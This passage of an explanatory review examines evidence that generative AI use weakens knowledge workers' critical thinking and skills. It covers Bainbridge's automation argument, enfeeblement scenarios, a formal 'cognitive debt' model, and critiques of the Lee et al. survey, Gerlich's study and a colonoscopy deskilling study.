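# Generative AI and the erosion of critical thinking among knowledge workers

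## Why handing work to AI might weaken thinking

Generative AI, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, code or images on request. Knowledge workers, whose jobs mainly involve handling information (analysts, programmers, teachers, lawyers), now use it to read, draft and analyse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures in which 21% of US workers said by late 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Researchers have begun to ask whether these people think less critically as a result. The best-known study, a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, found that higher confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking.

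For example, an analyst at a chain of shops might write a report on the week's sales every Friday. She used to spend an afternoon pulling the figures, looking for what had changed, working out why, and writing it up. Now she pastes the figures into a chatbot, gets a draft in a minute, and spends twenty minutes tidying it.

A worker who writes her reports with a chatbot might be affected in three ways. *Reduced effort* means she thinks less critically while working on them than she used to. *Reduced learning* means she understands or remembers less of what a report contains, so she may have no answer when her manager asks why sales fell in the north. *Skill loss* is the decline of an ability she already had, so after two years she may write a worse report without the chatbot than she could have written at the start. A fourth possibility, *enfeeblement*, is that so many people lose so much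 ability that society can no longer oversee AI or manage without it.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. If the chatbot mostly saves her typing and making tables, she works less hard, but she may still check the draft against the figures and know what happened that week as well as before. She may forget this week's report by Monday and still write next week's well without help. She may also lose the skill entirely while a colleague keeps it, and that can be harmless, just as most people today can safely be unable to shoe a horse as long as there are farriers.

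The claims also require different evidence. Watching her work on a Friday shows only how much effort she makes. Asking her about the report's contents tests what she learned. Measuring skill loss requires testing her without AI and comparing the result with a record of what she could do before. To study enfeeblement, a researcher would have to examine whether firms and governments can still catch and correct their systems' errors.

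A worker who has never written a report without a chatbot may be as helpless without it as one who has forgotten how. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human ability, calls this "never-skilling" and distinguishes it from deskilling, in which people lose a skill they once had. The distinction matters because a society can lose an ability even if no individual does, when the people who have it retire and nobody with the skill replaces them.

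### Critical thinking and cognitive offloading

Critical thinking here means analysing, combining and judging information before relying on it. Researchers often break it down with Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of teaching goals that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published in 1956. Its six activities are knowledge (recalling a fact), comprehension (grasping what it means), application (using it on a new case), analysis (taking material apart), synthesis (building something new from the parts) and evaluation (judging the result). The analyst used all six in her old Friday routine. She remembered last month's figures, understood what a margin is, applied the seasonal adjustment, split the fall in sales by region, put together an explanation for it, and asked herself whether she believed that explanation.

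Some definitions of critical thinking centre on assessing arguments, and others on a habit of doubt. A worker could score well by one definition and badly by another, so two studies that both report on "critical thinking" may have measured different things.

The analyst's use of her chatbot is an example of cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines this as physical action that changes what a task requires a person to process, so that it takes less mental work. Its everyday examples seem harmless, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. But Margondai and colleagues summarise the research as showing a trade-off, in which people perform better immediately but have weaker unaided memory and skill for whatever they offloaded. People also often misjudge their own abilities when deciding what to offload.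 Some of this research is shaky. Parts of a famous 2011 result, that people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up, have repeatedly failed to replicate.

### The argument from disuse

The worry that a machine can weaken the person it helps is older than chatbots. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this could happen in industrial plants, where computers were taking over from human operators.

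In Bainbridge's account, the designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The machine runs the plant on ordinary days while the operator watches, so the operator stops practising. Bainbridge argues that the operator's knowledge then fades because people retrieve efficiently only what they use often, and because this sort of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. A classroom course does not replace this practice. When something breaks, the operator has to take over with less skill than before, although the plant's unusual state calls for more skill than average.

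Monitoring a system does not keep an operator alert. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display they are watching. Plants tried to make operators pay attention by requiring them to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

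The same argument applies to the analyst who has a chatbot draft her weekly sales report. For fifty weeks the drafts are fine. In the fifty-first, someone has changed how the database counts returned goods, and the draft explains a fall in sales that never happened. To catch the error, she needs a feel for the numbers, which she developed by writing routine reports herself and has not exercised since she handed them to the chatbot. If she passes the draft on, that is *overreliance*, which means accepting incorrect AI output.

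Bainbridge reasoned from general facts about memory and skill and did not measure operators before and after automation. Later work on pilots provides some of the missing evidence. Margondai and colleagues report that, in a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact, while the skills closest to an analyst's got worse: keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next.

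The harm from losing skills through disuse depends largely on whether a worker is still needed for the hard cases. If the chatbot handles unusual weeks better than she would have at her best, losing her skill does the firm little harm. Bainbridge described a similar situation, in which a plant uses a computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must check that it is doing the job well. On that view, disuse remains a concern as machines improve, but the concern shifts from whether people can take over from the machine to whether they can check its work.

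Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. For an analyst, the equivalent might be working without the chatbot one Friday a month. This looks more urgent given Bainbridge's observation that the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also observed that the first generation of supervisors had been manual operators, with skills that later generations would have no chance to acquire.

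### The reply from calculators

One counterargument is that offloading work frees the mind for better things. Plato also condemned writing on much the same grounds, and few people now believe that literacy weakened thinking.

The best evidence that tools need not weaken thinking comes from schools. Margondai and colleagues report two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others), one of 79 classroom studies in 1986 and one of 54 in 2003, which found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That evidence is weaker than its size suggests, because older people whose minds are already failing may give up their computers. The calculator studies are more relevant, but only tests taken without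 a calculator can show whether pupils lost skill, because tests taken with one measure what pupil and calculator can do together. Pupils also have a teacher and a syllabus to guide them, unlike an analyst using AI to meet a deadline.

The evidence on GPS is less reassuring than the evidence on calculators. People who habitually navigate by GPS have worse spatial memory and showed a steeper decline in it over three years, according to a 2020 study that Margondai and colleagues cite. GPS plans the whole route, whereas a calculator does one step of a problem that the pupil still has to set up.

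A chatbot that drafts and reasons looks more like the second. In Bloom's terms, a calculator takes over part of application, whereas the analyst's chatbot can recall the figures, explain them, split them by region, write the account and, if she asks, criticise it. Margondai and colleagues propose that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, while generative AI takes over the composition as well. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support, which seems right. A calculator is also so rarely wrong that people can rely on it without being good at long division. A chatbot's draft can contain errors that only a competent analyst would spot, so using it safely requires analytical skill, which may weaken with use of the chatbot.

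The calculator comparison is still useful because it shows that offloading a task differs from offloading the practice that builds a skill, a distinction Riva and colleagues also draw. If the analyst hands over the formatting and spends the saved hour asking why the north is doing badly, she may become a better analyst. But the calculator argument depends on her spending the hour that way, and using a chatbot doesn't guarantee that she will.

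### From one worker to a whole society

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, traces the use of "enfeeblement" in writing on AI risk to *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell pictured people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) listed human enfeeblement as a type of risk and added that people whose judgement has weakened may mismanage the other dangerous technologies they have inherited. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, included enfeeblement among eight hazards that they called speculative but that might contribute to an existential catastrophe, one that permanently curtails humanity's potential.

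People may let AI weaken their thinking because exertion is tiring. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) supposes that even well-designed machines might offer to stand back so that humanity keeps its vigour, but that short-sighted people would build machines a little more helpful than that. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a more economic explanation. As AI does more work faster and more cheaply, organisations cede control to it to keep up with rivals. Displaced people find it hard to return, and few have any reason to acquire knowledge or skill. Thinking could then weaken because people have little incentive to learn, even if nobody's existing abilities fade through disuse.

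Put together, the arguments give a path from the analyst to a society that cannot correct its AI systems:

1. She loses the skill of writing and checking the report, and with it some of her ability to tell when the chatbot is wrong. So she leans on it more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, gives this feedback loop a central place.
2. Analysts elsewhere lose the same skill in the same years, because they use similar tools for similar tasks.
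3. Firms stop paying for people who can do the work unaided, and rebuild their procedures around the AI.
4. Juniors no longer learn by doing the ordinary cases. When the last experienced analysts retire, nobody can teach the work.
5. Errors now pass unseen. Where somebody does notice one, switching the system off would stop the business, since no other way of working remains.
6. People keep the legal right to overrule or withdraw the AI and can no longer use it.

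*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) focuses on the last two steps and examines whether delegation remains reversible in practice. It says that independent fallback systems, retained experts and rehearsed changeover procedures would break the chain. ARCHES recommends tracking abilities such as literacy, numeracy and attention span across the population, so that a widespread decline would be noticed. Markets might also slow the process. A firm that loses money on bad reports has a reason to pay for someone who can catch them, and scarcity would raise that person's wage. But this works only while somebody can still tell that the reports are bad, which step 5 puts in doubt.

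Two later arguments resemble enfeeblement but differ from it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argued that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and other systems through a series of small advances, with no hostile AI and no sudden leap. This could happen even to excellent analysts if institutions no longer needed them, so keeping skills alive would not be enough to prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. Rousse accepts the danger Russell named but thinks the deeper loss is one of care, meaning the capacity to be drawn into things and commit to them. Care includes the skill of putting a vague concern into words, which people don't practise when an AI drafts the words for them.

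### A formal model of the decline

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, turned part of this story into mathematics. The central quantity is cognitive capital, a person's unaided ability to reason, check and apply knowledge to new problems. Its equation is

k(t+1) = (1 − δ) · k(t) + ℓ(1 − a) + ν · x

A person's ability next period equals their present ability minus the fraction δ that fades, plus what they learn from work done unaided, plus what they gain from deliberate practice. The share of demanding work that goes to the AI is *a*, which runs from 0 to 1, and ℓ is a learning curve that turns the remaining share, 1 − a, into new ability. The amount of practice is *x*, and ν measures how effective it is.

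The analyst starts with an ability of 1 and loses 4% of it each period, the rate in Meng's own simulation. Meng leaves the shape of ℓ open, so this example assumes that learning is proportional to unaided work and that a full load adds 0.04 each period, just enough to replace what fades. Without AI, her ability stays at 1. If she hands three-quarters of the demanding work to AI and does no extra practice, the remaining quarter adds only 0.01, and after one period her ability is 0.96 + 0.01 = 0.97. It keeps falling toward 0.25, where learning balances fading.

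The middle column below shows that case. The right-hand column differs only in the assumption that the first hours of unaided work teach the most, so that a quarter of the work brings five-eighths of the learning.

| Period | Learning proportional to unaided work | First hours teach the most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Long run | 0.25 | 0.63 |

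Both curves satisfy Meng's conditions, but they describe rather different outcomes for the analyst. Deliberate practice that added 0.03 a period would keep her at 1 in the middle column and more than offset the loss in the other.

The decline therefore comes from three assumptions: ability fades without use, work handed to the AI teaches nothing, and people do not practise enough to compensate. The second matters most, and Meng makes it true by definition, because using AI as a tutor or a checker counts as handing over no work (a = 0). An analyst who challenges a chatbot's draft and learns from it is therefore outside the case that produces the decline.

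Meng extends the argument from one person to a fragile society by adding a backlog of work that people have produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct themselves. Meng calls this backlog cognitive debt, though Kosmyna and colleagues use the term for a later mental harm from having let an AI do the work. In Meng's account, the backlog compounds faster than ability fades, and the chance of a crisis rises with the ratio of backlog to ability. People judge the risk only from the crises they have seen, so every quiet period makes them feel safer and delegate more, which increases the real danger. When a crisis comes, firms with output targets may patch the AI's failures with more AI.

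Meng concedes that this divergence depends on people misjudging the risk, and that someone who understood the whole system would not necessarily grow more confident in quiet times. The model's treatment of AI is weaker. AI quality has a fixed ceiling and falls as reliance grows, and the chance of a crisis does not depend on that quality. Real systems have improved fast, and better AI should make failures rarer. But in Meng's equations better AI also leads people to delegate more, and Bainbridge's operators had the least practice where the machinery was most reliable.

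In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) let AI either raise or lower people's ability to reason about new problems and their accumulated knowledge. Under some settings of the model, if the link from reasoning to knowledge gradually weakens, the stable state in which people keep both disappears. Under others, AI leaves people more able than before. The researchers describe irreversible decline as a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

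## The survey of knowledge workers by Lee et al.

Meng's model of declining ability assumes that people learn nothing from work they hand to AI, which is more plausible if they stop thinking about that work. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about their thinking when they use AI in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). Lee was at Carnegie Mellon University and the other six researchers were at Microsoft.

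Lee et al. recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all used ChatGPT. Each participant described three real tasks, ideally one where the AI created something, one where it supplied information and one where it gave advice. This produced 936 usable examples. For instance, a teacher had generated a picture about hand-washing for a school presentation, and a nurse had drafted a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients.

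For each example, participants answered yes or no to whether they had done any "reflective/critical thinking" during the task, such as reflecting on how they used the tool and what it produced. The researchers had already shown them what might count, including checking the tone of an email or verifying a piece of code. Participants also rated how much effort each of the six activities in Bloom's taxonomy had taken compared with working without AI, on a five-point scale from "much less effort" to "much more effort". Finally, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

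The yes/no question involves no comparison with work done without AI. Someone who answered "no" about a meeting summary might have written it just as thoughtlessly without AI. Participants made that comparison only in the effort ratings, for which they had to remember or imagine doing the task unaided.

### Confidence and critical thinking

Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples (59%). To see what distinguished these examples from the others, Lee and colleagues used logistic regression, which relates the odds of a "yes" to several factors at once. The odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no", so a 60% chance means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In outline, their equation is

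log(odds of yes) = participant's intercept − 0.69 × confidence in the AI + 0.26 × confidence in oneself + 0.31 × confidence in evaluating output + 0.52 × tendency to reflect + other factors

Some people say yes to almost everything, so three answers from one of them are weaker evidence than answers from three different people. Giving each participant a separate intercept, or starting level, accounts for this. It does not remove every difference between people, and the coefficients still combine comparisons between one person's tasks with comparisons between different people.

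| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of "yes" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI, per point | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in oneself, per point | +0.26 | 1.30 |
| Confidence in evaluating output, per point | +0.31 | 1.36 |
| Tendency to reflect on one's work, per standard deviation | +0.52 | 1.68 |
| General trust in AI, per standard deviation | −0.01 | 0.99 |

Suppose the analyst who writes the weekly sales report has a 60% chance of answering "yes" when she rates her confidence in the chatbot at 3. At a rating of 4, with everything else equal, her odds halve from 1.5 to 0.75, so her chance falls to 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. At 5, her odds halve again to 0.375, a chance of about 27%. Confidence in herself has the opposite but weaker effect. If it also rose by a point when her confidence in the chatbot rose from 3 to 4, her chance would fall from 60% to 49% instead of 43%.

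General trust in AI had no detectable effect on the answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ratings for each task may already have captured any effect of general trust. The type of task, the participant's age and gender, and the occupation's exposure to automation had no detectable effect either.

### What "less effort" could mean

Most of the effort ratings point in the same direction. The percentages below exclude examples where the participant considered the activity irrelevant. The last column shows how much the effort rating, which runs from −2 to +2, changes with each extra point of confidence in the AI.

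| Activity | Less effort | More effort | Change per point of confidence in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 72% | 4% | −0.11 |
| Comprehension | 79% | 5% | −0.13 |
| Application | 69% | 5% | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |
| Analysis | 72% | 4% | −0.15 |
| Synthesis | 76% | 5% | −0.12 |
| Evaluation | 55% | 16% | −0.23 |

Higher confidence in the AI was related to lower effort in five of the six activities, but the differences were modest. Even between the lowest and highest confidence, the rating for evaluation differed by less than one step on the scale. AI made evaluation harder in about one example in six, compared with about one in twenty for the other activities. People who were more confident in their own ability reported slightly more effort in applying and evaluating.

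Lee and colleagues give four possible explanations for a worker reporting less effort in critical thinking. The worker may be thinking as critically as before but finding it easier with the chatbot's support, may have left the critical thinking to the chatbot, may be doing less of it overall, or may be confusing an easier job overall with thinking less critically. The claim of reduced effort holds only under the second and third explanations, and the ratings alone cannot show which of the four is correct.

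Some participants' written comments fit the benign reading. One participant used to rely on several rounds of checks by other people when editing text, but could now ask the AI for alternative versions and compare them alone. That person may have been judging more drafts than before, with less trouble.

### From doing the work to checking it

The comments also suggest that AI changes which parts of a task need thought. Lee and colleagues describe three shifts:

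- **From gathering information to verifying it.** A participant doing market research got an overview of an industry at once, without reading press reports and subscribing to newsletters. But a lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws had to spend time checking them, because it tended to invent material that supported the lawyer's argument.
- **From solving problems to integrating answers.** ChatGPT could explain a programmer's problem without a long search for people who had faced something similar. Another participant found that fitting generated code into existing code took more effort than writing it would have.
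- **From doing a task to stewardship**, which means directing the AI, judging its work and remaining responsible for the result. One participant who generated images had to decide what to draw, work out how to describe it to the AI, and then correct the "wacky outputs".

Generative AI seems to create less work than it saves. Of the 319 participants, 111 mentioned that finding information took less effort, while 56 mentioned the extra effort of verifying it. For problem-solving, the figures were 77 and 19. Comments volunteered in a survey are only a rough guide to how common an experience is, but these agree with the ratings.

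Some participants did not check the AI's output at all. Lee and colleagues sort the reasons into barriers of awareness, motivation and ability. One participant, who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, was sure it could do this and so never considered whether the result needed thought, which is a barrier of awareness. A sales representative faced a barrier of motivation, because they had to meet a daily quota or risk being fired, so they used AI to work faster and had little time to think about the result. Another participant lacked the ability to improve a document written with ChatGPT, even after colleagues criticized it.

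Fear of a bad outcome prompted critical thinking most often. It was mentioned by 116 participants, while only 13 mentioned wanting to develop a skill. One of the 13 studied the AI's corrections to his emails and found that his later emails needed fewer.

Microsoft Research's summary, *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* (2025), goes further, stating that participants reported putting more effort into critical thinking with AI than without it when the stakes were high, and less when tasks were routine. That may well be true, but the questionnaire included no rating of stakes, so the regressions could not test it. *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, by Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues, makes the more cautious claim that people who see a task as low-stakes may review the output less critically.

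### How far the result goes

The association between confidence in AI and critical thinking is strong, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the survey cannot establish that confidence causes people to think less. Critical thinking could instead affect confidence, as when an analyst checks a draft, finds mistakes and trusts the AI less. The difficulty of the task, which the questionnaire did not measure, could also explain both. People expect AI to do well at correcting spelling, for example, and that task calls for little critical thought with or without AI. The confidence questions also came after the questions about critical thinking, so participants who had just admitted to not checking might have rated the AI more highly to justify not checking.

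Thinking less critically can also be sensible when a chatbot gets a task right nearly every time, because the worker can then save her scrutiny for other work. Lee and colleagues did not assess whether the outputs were correct, so they could not distinguish well-placed confidence from overreliance.

Self-report is a particular problem for this subject because people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking, so Lee and colleagues asked about actions that would be signs of it. Even so, some participants mistook the ease of using AI for a reduction in critical thinking, often when they were satisfied with the output. Participants' self-confidence may also have been a poor guide to their real expertise.

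The sample also limits the result. About 72% of participants were under 35, all used AI at least weekly, and all were fluent in English. The argument from disuse is partly about older workers with long experience of doing the job by hand, and the sample included few of them. Because the survey included no non-users, it cannot show how people who use AI differ from people who don't.

The survey provides evidence about reduced effort and little else. It did not test what participants remembered about their tasks or what they could do without AI, so it does not measure reduced learning or skill loss, let alone enfeeblement.

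### "Atrophied and unprepared"

Much of the press nonetheless reported that the study had found a loss of ability. 404 Media's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”* took its headline from a sentence in the paper. Al-Sibai's *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (2025) and Live Science's *Using AI reduces your critical thinking skills, Microsoft study warns* quoted the same sentence as the researchers' own view.

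The sentence comes from the second paragraph of the introduction, before the paper describes the survey. It summarises Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation and begins "As Bainbridge noted". All three outlets left out those words when they quoted it, so readers could not tell that the passage described a theory more than forty years old. Berger (2025), in *AI might already be warping our brains*, traced the phrase to "past findings" in the body of the article, but the headline presented it as the new study's warning.

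404 Media and Al-Sibai also wrote that the more people use AI, the less critical thinking they do, but Lee and colleagues did not include the amount of use in their regressions. Their result concerns confidence, and a person can use AI often without trusting it. The research paper *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) has since repeated the mistake, attributing to the survey a link between frequent use and lower mental effort.

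Some of the paper's wording encouraged readers to conclude that generative AI erodes critical thinking. Its list of contributions describes confidence in the tool as "often diminishing independent problem-solving", which the survey did not measure. Its conclusion also raises the possibility of diminished skill. That claim is qualified with "potentially", but headlines rarely include such qualifiers.

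### Later surveys

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, reused the yes/no question and the three confidence questions with 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye. They tightened the yes/no question by excluding students who said yes but could not identify anything they had done that counted as critical thinking. They found no direct link between confidence and critical thinking.

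This apparent failure to replicate comes from a weak test. Akgun and Toker combined the three kinds of confidence into one score, although in the earlier survey confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking and the other two with more. Lee and colleagues' three coefficients sum to −0.12 (−0.69 + 0.26 + 0.31), so a one-point rise in all three kinds of confidence would go with little change in critical thinking. A combined score could therefore hide the original result even if it held exactly. The students also rated their confidence in general, whereas the workers had rated it for a particular task.

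Students who deliberately divided work between themselves and the AI, or who reworked its output, were somewhat more likely to report critical thinking. The link with reworking is partly a matter of definition, since considering alternatives to a draft and transforming it already involves thinking critically about it.

Lee and colleagues' participants mostly asked a chatbot for something and then judged the answer, whereas many programmers now supervise agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions such as editing files and running commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Agents reduced the mental effort of tasks for 72% of the developers, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most common difficulty was understanding and reviewing code they had not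 written. Half of the sample reported both a lighter workload and demanding supervision, so asking only whether AI saves effort would miss much of what changed.

Developers who checked an agent's code carefully did not necessarily check its actions carefully. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. This compares with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve some actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who reported none). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve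 more actions. The finding suggests that removing the awareness barrier described by Lee and colleagues would not be enough to make people check more carefully.

About half of the developers protected their skills by choosing to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise. This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators of automated plants should sometimes run them by hand.

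AI has also complicated the survey method. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. Most of the discarded submissions were completed suspiciously fast, but in five the respondent identified as a bot or language model, and one rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:".

A survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, also found that supervising AI can be tiring. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that work requiring close oversight of AI was associated with 14% more mental effort and 12% more mental fatigue. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced fatigue from using or overseeing AI "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Respondents had to judge the cause of their own tiredness, so this figure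 is not very reliable. More effort also does not necessarily mean better thinking, since some respondents reported making more small mistakes when they felt this fatigue.

Interviews with recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) come closer to showing skill loss. Junior recruiters feared that they could not do parts of their job without AI, though others had used it to acquire new skills. A senior recruiter described a team that had ranked candidates using an AI-generated scoring guide nobody had reviewed. The researchers treat this as negligence amounting to deskilling, but people who skip a check may still be able to do it, and finding out would require testing them without AI.

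## Observational studies of AI use and ability

Lee and colleagues asked workers how hard they thought while using AI, which reveals little about how well they can think. To study ability itself, Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, recruited 666 people in the UK through social media, gave them a 23-question survey and interviewed 50 of them. Gerlich concludes that frequent users of AI tools have weaker critical thinking skills, largely because they do more cognitive offloading.

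### What the questionnaire measured

The Decoder's *Frequent AI use linked to lower critical thinking scores, research shows* reported that the scores came from a standardised test, the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment. That test has 25 multiple-choice questions and 25 tasks in which people write their own answers, such as designing an experiment. Gerlich's questionnaire, printed in the paper's appendix, includes no test questions. Four questions cover age, gender, education and occupation, and in the other 19 people rate themselves from 1 to 6.

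To measure critical thinking, Gerlich asked people questions such as how often they evaluate their sources and how confident they are that they can tell fake news from real news. None of the questions has a right answer, so an analyst who believes doctored charts could still get a top score if she thinks of herself as careful. The Decoder's mistake is understandable, because Gerlich described the scores as "measured by comprehensive assessments like the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment".

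The other measures are also loose. The question about how often people use AI gives virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, not chatbots. The questions about offloading concern search engines, smartphones and other digital devices, so they do not show what people hand over to AI. One critic, summarised by the University of Maine at Presque Isle in *Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study ...*, objected that many questions meant to measure different things are nearly the same. For instance, Gerlich counted using AI "to find information or solve problems" as AI use, and searching online for an answer instead of working it out as offloading. If people answer such similar questions similarly, AI use and offloading will correlate strongly.

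### The mediation result

Gerlich used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between AI use and critical thinking could be explained by offloading. Each extra point of AI use was associated with a critical thinking score 0.42 points lower. Offloading accounted for 0.25 points of that difference. Heavier users of AI offloaded more, and people who offloaded more rated their own critical thinking lower. The remaining 0.17 points were not explained by offloading.

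This calculation divides up a correlation on the assumption that AI use comes first, offloading second and weaker thinking last. It cannot test that order, because Gerlich questioned each person only once. The same answers would also fit if people who dislike working things out turn to their phones, and later to AI. Gerlich acknowledges that the study relies on self-report and recommends following people over several years, but still states that heavy AI use "negatively impacts critical thinking".

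The interviews do not show which came first either. One participant said of using AI, "It's like I'm losing my ability to think critically." This is evidence of worry, but people can worry about losing a skill whether or not they have lost it.

### Inconsistencies in the results

The paper gives two different sets of correlations for the same three measures. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

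| Pair of measures | Correlation matrix | Summary of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

In a simple mediation model with only these three measures, offloading would account for about 38% of the link between AI use and critical thinking under the first set and about 57% under the second. Gerlich's own mediation figures give 60%.

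Gerlich also says that an analysis of variance, which compares groups' average scores, shows that critical thinking falls as AI use rises. But the results table covers only education, gender, occupation and age. In that table, education accounts for more than three-quarters of the variation in critical thinking scores, whereas the correlation of 0.34 that Gerlich reports elsewhere implies about 12%.

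In September 2025 the journal published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), which replaced a second table that had duplicated this one. Gerlich stated that the conclusions were unaffected. However, the correction did not add AI use to the first table, and the two tables still share their main figures for education and gender. These matching figures are hard to explain, because one table is supposed to cover critical thinking scores and the other how often people read books, solve puzzles or debate.

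Another analysis used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The model explained 37% of the variation in critical thinking scores, but only 12% under cross-validation, which tests it on people whose data were not used to train it. The lower figure is the better measure of how well someone's AI use and background predict their score, and it is modestly better than chance.

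The sample is also unusual, with 48% of participants holding a doctorate and 22% in top management. Gerlich justified the sample size with a formula that assumes random sampling, but the participants were volunteers, and having more of them does not make them more typical. The paper also describes two of the interviewees it quotes as high school graduates, although its breakdown of the 666 participants includes nobody whose education ended at high school.

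In Gerlich's self-selected, highly educated sample, people who said they used AI more also said they checked information less. This fits the claim of reduced effort, but the study did not measure skill loss.

### Doctors who had used AI

The best-known study comparing professionals' unaided performance before and after they began using AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It used records from four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen. Because it was an image-recognition system, not generative AI, the study tests the argument that skills decline with disuse in a visual task rather than in writing or analysis.

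After the clinics introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. The decline remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

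The clinics also became busier between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients.

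Detection also fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, including a drop of 12 percentage points at the clinic that began at 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

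The results with the AI on give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 procedures, compared with 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. In randomised trials, this kind of AI has raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Either the doctors had declined so far that the AI could not make up the difference, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, but a change in patients is at least as plausible. They suggest that some trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped.

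Even a real decline might not be a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and attention can recover faster than ability. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) instead proposed "skill reallocation", in which doctors who expect the AI to point out growths may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or judging which growths matter. That could be beneficial while the AI is on, but it does not help patients whose doctors miss adenomas when it is off.

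Three of the study's authors, replying to van de Sande and colleagues, called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said that trials must determine whether the effect is real. Press coverage was less cautious. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) presented the study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities, though it also quoted one of the study's authors, Yuichi Mori, as wanting more studies to confirm the finding.

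### A later study that found no decline

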